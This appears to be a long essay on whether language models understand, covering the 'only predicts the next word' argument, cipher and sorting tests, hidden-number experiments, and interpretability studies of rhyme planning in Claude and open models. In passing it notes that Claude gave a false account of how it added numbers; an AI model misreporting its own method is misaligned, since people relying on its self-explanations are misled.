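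A choice of words can still have consequences. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables, because imported vegetables were taxed and imported fruit was not. Nobody disputed that tomatoes are botanically fruit. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in which four scientists ask whether an AI system understands anxiety. The first has studied its internal representations, the second its test results, and the third its training and history, while the fourth asks whether it has ever felt anxious. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it should be allowed to prescribe medication.

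Chen and colleagues suggest choosing an account of understanding to suit the purpose: abilities for a tool, internal models for a system that scientists want to learn from, and perhaps history and experience for a companion or therapist. The dispute then becomes one about what people need from a system. This pluralism also needs some limit on the number of senses of "understanding". Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four senses, then asks whether they are separate, since several seem to develop together as a model masters language.

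Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that people need the concept of understanding to decide whether to trust a model. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to believe its diagnosis. A mathematical description of the network doesn't help her, because it fits good and bad diagnoses equally well. A score of 95 per cent on a medical test doesn't help either, since this unusual case may be among the failures. She could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She ends up asking whether the diagnosis depends on the causes and symptoms that matter, and they argue that this is the same as asking whether the model understands, even if she avoids the word.

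The argument shows that the doctor needs to tell a sound process from a lucky shortcut, but not that a sound process is enough for understanding. If she can check the answer with a blood test, it matters much less how the model reached it.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing when the case at hand correctly activates internal mechanisms that adequately reflect the structure of the subject, and those mechanisms control the output. They call the accuracy and generality of these mechanisms the *depth* of understanding, and the reliability with which the model uses them its *hold*. The New York taxi network shows the difference. Vafa and colleagues inferred from its impossible streets that it had no coherent map. In a later study with a colleague, Queloz and Beckmann recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the network's activity, but found that on detours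 and unusually long journeys it lost track of where the taxi was on that map. Critics who judge the network by its routes and defenders who point to its map are therefore both right about it, but a passenger needs the network to use the map reliably.

A hospital could have a full account of what a model understands and still not know how far to trust the results, because they also depend on how doctors use the model. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a follow-up using the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources.

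A school choosing an AI tutor, by contrast, should care whether it can explain the subject and spot what a pupil has misunderstood, and much less whether it does sums the way it teaches them. Claude's explanation about carrying the one was false as a report of its own method, but it is a good lesson in addition.

Deciding who is legally responsible for a chatbot's answers may not require asking whether it understands them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin cites, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible for itself. The tribunal did not need a theory of understanding to decide this. A court asking whether an airline had been careless might still want to know how reliably its chatbot could answer such questions, but an account of the chatbot's abilities would be enough for that.

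## What it means to say that a model only predicts the next word

Many people think that because a chatbot only predicts the next word, they can rule out understanding without first defining it. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that language models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper, who quotes him in *The Argument*, says that newspapers and magazines love printing this claim. Some academics make similar claims. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) says that language models "have no minds" and are statistical models that manipulate language.

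People who say that a model only predicts the next word may be describing any of three things:

- its output, which the model produces one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability;
- its training, which adjusted the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token of existing text;
- its inner procedure, if they mean that the model works out its answer from how often words have followed one another, and does nothing else.

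The claim that a model only predicts the next word is true of the output of nearly all chatbots and of part of their training. It would be a strong reason to deny understanding only if it were also true of the model's inner procedure, and that doesn't follow from what is true of the output and training.

### Any text can come out one word at a time

Suppose a physics teacher always answers a certain question with one of three sentences. She chooses the whole sentence before she speaks, with the probabilities in the second column of this table. The other columns give the probability of each word for a listener who has heard the words before it.

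| Sentence | Whole sentence | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones fall fast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers fall slowly | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feathers float down | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

"Feathers" has a probability of 0.6 because two of the sentences begin with it. After "Feathers", the words "fall" and "float" are equally likely. Multiplying along the second row gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, which is the probability of the whole sentence. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for texts of any length:

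P(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

A machine that drew one word at a time from the last three columns would produce each sentence exactly as often as the teacher does, so nobody could tell from a transcript of any length which of them chose whole sentences in advance.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for any source of text, whether a physicist, a poet or a committee, some next-token predictor can reproduce it exactly. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account, suggests treating the training target as the probabilities defined by all the text on Earth, including a great deal written by people who understood their subject.

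One can truthfully say that a pocket calculator, too, only predicts the next digit, but it does so by multiplying. After "17 × 24 =", it assigns a probability of 1 to the digit "4" and 0 to every other digit. It then assigns 1 to "0" and, after that, 1 to "8", so the probability of the whole answer, 408, is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Even the first digit depends on the whole calculation, since "4" is right only because the product lies between 400 and 499.

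Producing text token by token therefore doesn't rule out any ability. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) makes the stronger claim that such models can carry out any computation a computer can. To support this, it lets the text grow longer than the model can read at once. The model reads a stretch of fixed length, the program adds the new token to the end of the text, and the stretch moves forward by one token.

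Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call next-word explanations of a model's behaviour "explanatory but only trivially so", because they fit whatever the model happens to write, and compare them with explaining everything people do as matter in motion. A reader who commented on Piper's article insisted it was simply a fact that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage of their production. That is true as a description of the output, but it is equally true of the calculator, which can still multiply.

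### What the chain rule leaves open

The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a particular network can compute them or that training will find them.

The teacher's most probable first word is "Feathers", but the most probable of her three sentences is "Stones fall fast". A machine that took the most probable word at every step would therefore never produce that sentence. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the best complete text can be hard even when computing the next token's probability is easy.

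The same is true when the whole text has to meet a condition. Suppose the teacher's sentence has to end in "slowly". The probability that she begins with "Feathers" then rises from 0.6 to 1, but working this out requires checking every complete sentence. That is easy with three sentences but impossible with the 10⁴⁷⁰ texts that 100 tokens allow. A model that has to end a line on a rhyme faces this problem and needs some shortcut.

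Small errors may also build up. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, its chance of going wrong somewhere in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Some critics conclude from this calculation that no next-token predictor can give long, accurate answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that it shows only how a model might fail to carry out a plan, not that the model never learned one. A program around the model could check its work and go back when something went wrong. The calculation also assumes that the model cannot recover from a slip and that only one text is right, though "roughly 44 metres" is as correct as "about 44 metres".

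### What training rewards

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the token that actually comes next in a text, and it does the same when engineers supply replies for it to imitate. When the model is instead rewarded for writing a program that passes another program's tests, nobody has written down which token should come next. There may be a hundred correct programs, and any of them would earn the reward. After such training, a probability of 0.9 for a token is just the chance that the model will produce it, and no longer an estimate of how often some writer would use that token there.

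The difference is easy to see in chess. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats each move as a token and a complete game as a sentence. A network trained to predict the moves in amateurs' games will learn to predict their blunders. If it is then rewarded for winning, it will learn to avoid those blunders and may find moves that none of the amateurs played. Both before and after the reward training, the network gives a probability to every possible next move.

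Piper complains that calling a chatbot a next-word predictor is technically defensible but leaves readers knowing less than before. She borrows the term "highbrow misinformation" from Joseph Heath, who used it for claims about climate change that are rarely false but reliably mislead educated people. To show the difference post-training makes, she installed a purely pretrained GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the text with an invented president who was the first "ever to resign under fire".

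Today's chatbots don't do this, but comparing them with GPT-2 exaggerates the effect of post-training. GPT-2 was a weak model, and its successor, GPT-3, could add two-digit numbers after pretraining alone. Piper attributes almost all of chatbots' intelligent behaviour to post-training, while the commenter argues that almost all the information in a chatbot comes from pretraining. Both may be right, since a model can have information that it doesn't use until post-training teaches it to answer questions.

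A machine that can only produce likely text could still write something surprising on request, because a surprising sentence is the likely continuation once a user has asked for one. This weakens Piper's further argument that it is hard to see how such a machine could do so.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that post-training gives a language model a function beyond predicting the next word. In their view, a thing gets a new function when people rework it for a new use. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts, and many people use it as a lubricant. But its maker doesn't seem to have changed the formula to make it a better lubricant, so on this view it is still a water displacer.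 Language models are like Play-Doh in this respect, because companies have reworked them to answer questions and give advice.

They add that if we can say a model only predicts words, we could also say it only multiplies numbers. If we reject "only multiplies numbers" because training optimised the arithmetic for predicting words, we should also reject "just a next-word predictor" when later training has optimised the predictions for answering questions.

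This is a good argument about function, but a thing can have the function of answering questions without understanding them, as a calculator does. The argument also implies, oddly, that a model with only pretraining is just a next-word predictor, however much it has learned about physics.

Their other argument doesn't depend on post-training. They compare two hypothetical models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so explaining the difference between them requires describing what each has learned.

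### From the training to the procedure inside

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that saying a model only predicts the next word confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about arithmetic, not reproduction.

Alexander finds a closer parallel in how people learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. If that is right, a child learns to add partly because adding lets her predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though she doesn't experience herself as predicting anything. In Alexander's view, people and language models both learn by predicting, but what they learn to do is more than prediction.

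His best example is predicting where each line will break in a text with lines of equal width, a task that really does consist of predicting a token. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks how many characters the current line contains and how many it can hold. It represents these counts as positions on curves in six dimensions and compares them by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. A table of which words usually come before a line break couldn't do the same job, because the same word may fall anywhere in a line.

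The argument shows that one can't infer a model's procedure from its training objective, but it doesn't show that the procedure is thinking. Predictive coding is a theory about the brain, not an established fact, though the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it. Alexander also claims more than he needs to when he says that what goes on in a model looks like "good, normal thinking". Each procedure has to be examined individually, since Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without carrying the one, and Vafa's taxi network gave good directions while losing track of its location on the map.

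In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system can't have some ability because its operations can also be described in less impressive terms, such as calculation or next-token prediction. For example, describing a violinist as someone who drags horsehair across strings doesn't show that she can't play Bach.

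Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give two conditions that would have to hold for "it predicts the next word" to remove the need to say that a model understands. The two explanations would have to compete, so that accepting one meant rejecting the other, and next-word prediction would have to be the better explanation.

Saying that a model predicts the next word doesn't seem to conflict with saying that it understands or reasons. A neuroscientist could explain in terms of nerve cells why a woman waved to a bus driver, and she would still have waved because she wanted to catch the bus. The training objective doesn't exclude reasoning either, because many of the predictions it rewards are reasoning tasks. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a problem in logic. A model may solve it by logic or by remembering the sentence, and the objective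 doesn't determine which.

Next-token prediction is the simpler explanation of a model's answers, since it involves no mental states, but it is much less informative. Suppose a model correctly says where a character in a story will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out. If it did so because it can work out what other people believe, it should also answer correctly about different stories. Knowing only that it predicts the next token gives us no reason to expect it to succeed or fail on them.

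The same authors accept that the simpler explanation is sometimes the better one. Training text is full of people describing their feelings, which is enough to explain why a chatbot might describe feelings of its own. A critic could make the same argument about physics, since the text is also full of explanations of falling stones. That would account for a textbook answer about a stone and a bridge, but it is less convincing when the user asks something no textbook contains, because the model then needs a way to get from the text it has seen to the answer.

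### Three ciphers out of twenty-five

Knowing how a model was trained can still help us predict its mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better at common tasks than at equally difficult rare ones. They also expected it to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

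They tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "stone" becomes "tupof". There are 25 possible shifts, and anyone who can undo a shift of one and a shift of three can undo a shift of two. McCoy's team gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences in each cipher, told it the shift and showed it an example:

| Shift | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly | Where the shift is common |
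|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | Explanations of how ciphers work |
| 3 | 76% | Accounts of Julius Caesar, who used it |
| 13 | 51% | Online forums, where it hides spoilers |
| 2 | 2% | Nowhere in particular |

GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on each of the other shifts, but its mistakes were fluent. With a shift of 12, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

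The 51 per cent for a shift of 13 was for ordinary sentences. When the coded message was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", accuracy fell to 13 per cent. McCoy's team explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model is unsure how to decode a word. The coded letters fit the correct word, which is rare, with a likelihood of 0.6, and a common but wrong word with a likelihood of 0.4. If the common word is ten times as probable beforehand, it scores higher, at 0.4 × 10 = 4 against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the model could decode perfectly, the wrong word's likelihood would be zero, and how common it is would make no difference. The team claim only that models behave as if they carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

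Sorting gives some evidence that models do worse on rare tasks because the tasks are rare, and not simply because they are harder. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order, the rarer task, only 32 per cent of the time. With numbers, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, which web pages mention about equally often.

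These results show that a claim about next-word training can lead to successful predictions. But McCoy's team also had to use facts about how common each task is on the internet and how neural networks learn from examples. They concluded only that some tasks would be harder for a model than others, not that any would be impossible. They asked GPT-4 for the answer straight away and acknowledged that it might do much better if it worked in steps.

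A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. o1 was right every time when it had to form a word from the first letters of a list of words. When it had to use the second letters, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4. But the gap reappeared on harder material, such as sorting words that all began with "i". o1 was also still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

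GPT-4 and o1 are several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence of what chatbots can do now, but the method is still in use. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives small models random strings of letters and asks which shift produced them. Since random letters are no evidence for any shift, a steady preference for one shift must come from the model.

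On an ability-based account, the GPT-4 of 2023 had learned three shift ciphers without understanding shift ciphers in general, at least when it had to answer at once. A teacher who tested it only on Caesar's cipher would have wrongly concluded that it understood them all.

### A route that is easy backwards

Next-token training can also keep a network from learning something it is able to learn. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) observes that predicting a token normally requires only a handful of earlier ones. Training therefore does not guarantee that the model will store a good summary of what it has read.

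Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which this kind of short-sightedness makes a model fail. The task is like finding a route on a railway map where five lines run from a central station, each with four further stops. The model gets a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stops and the name of one terminus, and has to list the stops from the centre to that terminus. It would have to try each line if it worked forwards from the centre, but working backwards is easy because only one line leads from the terminus to the centre.

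During training, the network sees the correct earlier stops whenever it predicts the next one. Given the first stop, it can find the second by looking for the pair that contains the first, and it can find each later stop the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every stop except the first, which is the only one that requires finding the right line. Once the network has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from predicting the later stops, so it has to discover the whole backwards method from the first stop alone.

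The networks learned 200,000 training maps perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did no better than picking a line at random, which is right one time in five when there are five lines. When the researchers put a network on a wrong line, it nearly always followed that line correctly to the end.

Even small networks learned the task when they were trained to list the stops in reverse. Hiding the correct stops during training also worked, though only on some of the easier maps. The same kinds of network could therefore represent the solution, but ordinary next-token training had failed to find it.

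The reversed version is still next-token prediction, so the experiment shows that whether next-token predictors learn to plan may depend on the order in which the text presents a solution. It doesn't show that they can't plan. A model that first wrote out the route backwards, as a reasoning model might, would avoid the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a similar problem arises with novels. An author has to invent a backstory that will resolve the conflict before writing the conflict, but a network can learn to predict the resolution from the pages before it without learning to plan the story. They admit that this would be hard to test.

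### A number that nobody chose

If a user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, the chatbot will say that it has. A person who says this has a number in mind, but a basic chatbot has nowhere to keep a number that isn't in the conversation. *State over Tokens* (2025) calls the sequence of tokens the "sole carrier of information" from one round of computation to the next. Programs often save some of the model's internal activity to avoid repeating work, but the model could recompute all of it from the text.

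Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models behave as if they had chosen a number. After the model had agreed to think of a number from 1 to 10, they asked "Is it 1?" in some conversations, "Is it 2?" in others, and so on up to 10, with 200 trials for each. If the model always has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of a "yes" must add up to 1, however often it picks each number.

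For most of the 17 models they added up to nearly 0, because these models answered no to all ten numbers. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close to the right total, at 1.085, and answered yes to 7 more often than to all the other numbers together. Its total for 1 to 10 was apparently close by coincidence, since the total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

A model could pass this test without any hidden storage. If it settled on 7 every time it processed the request, it would say yes to 7, no to everything else, and reach a total of exactly 1. GPT-4o came close to this when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.1. A basic chatbot can't have 7 in mind in one conversation and 4 in another when the two conversations are identical so far, although two people could.

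Huang's team also had models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, on average after about 41 questions. GPT-4o finished 13.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object, but their control suggests that this is only part of the cause. When they reminded GPT-4o of the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of all the objects, it still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of the games.

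The lack of private storage matters less when the text contains everything the model needs for a task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six models as they counted items in a list, and found that simple probes could read the running count from their internal activity. Moving the whole last-layer internal state from one prompt to another also moved the first token of the answer, but moving only the part the probe had read did not. When the models had to track objects that swapped places, they began to fail after three swaps if they answered at once, but they could recover the right arrangement by reasoning through the text.

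A plan can survive in the same way. The model has to rebuild it for every token, but the plan will come out much the same each time if the text so far points to it clearly enough. A secret number is different, because nothing in the text points to one number rather than another. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that systems built on language models need a private working memory, since the player who sets the word in hangman must keep it both fixed and hidden. A notepad hidden from the user would be enough. The model could write "7" on it before saying it was ready, and read it back before each answer.

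## What writing a rhyming poem shows

In a 1949 lecture, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until its own thoughts and feelings led it to produce a sonnet or a concerto. A poem that came from "the chance fall of symbols" would not count. The machine would also have to know that it had written the sonnet. According to *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, the lecture prompted the mathematician Alan Turing to write the paper that introduced the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation.

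Turing (1950) replied that if only felt emotion counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same goes for other people. He suggested questioning the machine instead, as an examiner questions a student to see whether she understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

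To give these answers, the machine has to know about metre, what winter suggests to people, and how a general phrase refers to the typical case. Someone who had only memorised the sonnet could not give them. The examination tests everything Jefferson asked for except whether the machine felt anything.

An examiner today would need a new poem, because chatbots have trained on Shakespeare's sonnet and on centuries of commentary about it. A chatbot's stated reason for choosing a word may also have nothing to do with how it chose the word, as with Claude's account of its addition. That matters less here, because "It wouldn't scan" is true or false of the line regardless of how the word was chosen, and many poets could not say how a word came to them.

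### What readers' approval is worth

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested whether readers could tell a chatbot's poems from those of real poets. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each poet, good or bad. Each of 1,634 people then read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the five poems that readers were least likely to take for human work were all by real poets. In a second experiment, participants tended to rate ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as beauty and rhythm.

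Porter and Machery's explanation is that ChatGPT's poems were simpler, so people who seldom read poetry found them easier to follow and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. About 90 per cent of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, but those with more experience did not do measurably better.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis read the whole collection and found the two kinds of poem easy to tell apart. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), he points out that nearly all the imitations have four-line stanzas with one of two rhyme schemes. A rule that attributes to ChatGPT every poem of that form, every Shakespearean sonnet and every poem consisting of one couplet is right about 88 per cent of the time. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classed 85 per cent of the 702 poems in a printed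 anthology as human work. One of the imitations calls art a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope". ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these findings don't show how well chatbots write now, but they do suggest that the readers failed because they had the wrong idea of what machine verse looks like.

Even if the poems were much better, readers' approval would be weak evidence of understanding. One of ChatGPT's 50 poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and another began with a complete stanza by Emily Dickinson. Readers' approval doesn't show whether a model composed a poem or remembered it. Post-training also rewards verse that people like.

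Approval also depends heavily on who is reading. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the poets' names. They praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and showed little enthusiasm for a sonnet by John Donne, but this doesn't show that Noyes understood more than Donne. Readers also don't know when to distrust their own judgment. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* cites studies, including some on poetry, in which people felt certain but did little better than chance.

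### A carrot and a rabbit

Researchers who can look inside a model can ask the narrower question of whether it has a rhyme ready before it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have done this in two ways. If it was *improvising*, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving" without considering the rhyme, and only then searched for a word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it". This is risky, because a line that began "His hunger was like a wolf's in the" would have no good way to end. If it was *planning*, it chose "rabbit" first and then wrote a line that led to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so we can't tell from the couplet which one the model used.

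Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Lindsey's team set out to show that the model did not plan. But when they traced which internal features led to "rabbit", they found important ones at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The last word of the first line, "it", activated features for its rhyming sound, and these activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", earlier in the second line, by strengthening features for comparisons.

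The researchers then altered the features at the line break:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it to suit.
- When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme.
- When they made the same change at any other point in the text, it had no effect on the last word.

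They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" added, its line ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit" instead.

The 70 per cent figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised or their method may have missed the features, and they could not tell which.

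### Looking for the plan in other models

Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment, because Anthropic does not release the weights of its models. Several groups have instead looked for similar plans in open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted this as planning only if an internal feature met two conditions. The feature had to promote a word that came later in the line, such as "habit". Weakening the feature early on also had to change the next word and at least one of the words between it and "habit", and remove "habit" from the line.

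No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" made a difference only at the very end, when cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". "Habit" fits both, so the model could have found it without planning it. This is good evidence of improvisation in one couplet, but the conditions are so strict that they could miss a model that had settled early on a rhyming sound without choosing a particular word.

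Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for plans of that looser kind in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They took lines ending in two different sounds, such as "-ick" and "-ain", and calculated the average difference between the two groups in the model's activity at the end of the line. Adding this difference at the end of a new first line pushed the model from one sound towards the other. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one Gemma model would normally write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With a push towards "-ain", it tended to end the line with "enduring sun and rain" instead. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as an ordinary rhyme did without the push.

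This alone does not show planning. In most of the models, the push worked only on the last word of the first line, where it may have changed only the model's record of what to rhyme with. A model that improvised and retrieved the sound at the last moment would also have produced the new rhyme.

Maar's team used a better test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what remained. The words "And stood for years, enduring every" don't show that the next word should rhyme with "brick", so if the model still tends to supply a word with the right sound, the earlier words in the line must have made that sound more likely. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal. But a line can pass the test even if only its last few words make the rhyme likely, as "sun and" does for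 "rain". In the Gemma model they studied most closely, the parts that carried the rhyme forward mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

### How far ahead, and in which models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) separates two things a plan should do. In *forward planning*, an early representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In *backward planning*, the representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned word so that it fits. Ameisen also worked on the study of Claude.

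Researchers first tested for a plan only one word long, using Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and choosing "an" over "a" requires planning the word "accountant" in advance. The model with 14 billion weights usually got "an" right, while the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made the successful models worse at choosing "an", so their choice depended partly on those features.

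Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model was given 985 first lines and wrote a rhyming second line about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' internal features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

To look for backward planning, the researchers took the second line that a model had written after this change and the one it had written without it, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model complete both lines while pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the changed line to lead up to the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish with a rhyming word, but it was not. Their traces suggest this was because the models mostly started the second line without preparing the rhyme, and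 looked back for the sound near the end. In a small minority of couplets, larger models did seem to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night". Both forward and backward planning increased with model size, but forward planning increased faster.

This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found signs of backward planning in every model. The two results are compatible if open models often prepare the last few words of a line but rarely the whole line. Claude also used "like" to lead up to "rabbit" only a few words ahead, though its plan was in place before the line began.

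Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, checked whether 14 open models keep a plan where Claude kept it, at the line break. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". While a model processed the first version, they replaced its activity at one position with its activity from the second version. Then they counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the results for four of the models, with the number of weights in billions after each name:

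| Model | New rhyme after replacing activity at the last word | New rhyme after replacing activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break mattered much. None of the others exceeded 7 per cent. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but most of the models relied on the earlier rhyming word instead. Anyone using probes alone would have wrongly concluded that those models were using a plan.

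The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 continuations of each. The experiment also shows only where a model gets its rhyme from. A model that keeps drawing on "fright" might still choose its words to suit that sound.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) gave the claim about the line break its hardest test, using four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. Jacopin added a feature for a new word at the line break, much as Lindsey's team had done, and let the model write the whole next line. This produced 8,640 lines across all conditions. The added word usually appeared immediately. In one set of 720 lines from a Gemma model, "around" was the first word 703 times, as in "Around the town, she went about." The effect had gone by the end of the line, and the rhyme had not changed to match the sound of the added word.

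The features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin had picked them for their direct effect on the next word. A further test avoided this problem by replacing all of the model's activity at the line break with its activity at the line break of a poem with a different rhyme. With the replacement, 11 of 1,260 lines used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jacopin ran this test on only one model, Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin says the plan was "not recovered" but does not claim that Lindsey and colleagues were wrong about Claude, a far larger model.

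The evidence for a plan at the line break is therefore good for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, and weak or absent for most of the other models. Since many of those models also rhyme well, a well-rhymed couplet is not evidence that the model planned it. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out, and so far they have done that with models much weaker than today's best.

### From the rhyme to the sense

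A model that chooses "like" because the line will end in "rabbit" is looking ahead. One clear case like this is enough to refute the idea that a system that produces one word at a time must choose each word without regard to later ones. It also counts towards understanding on a model-based account, at least if what is to be understood is the couplet as a form, because the model represents the requirement that the second line should rhyme and uses that representation to build the line.

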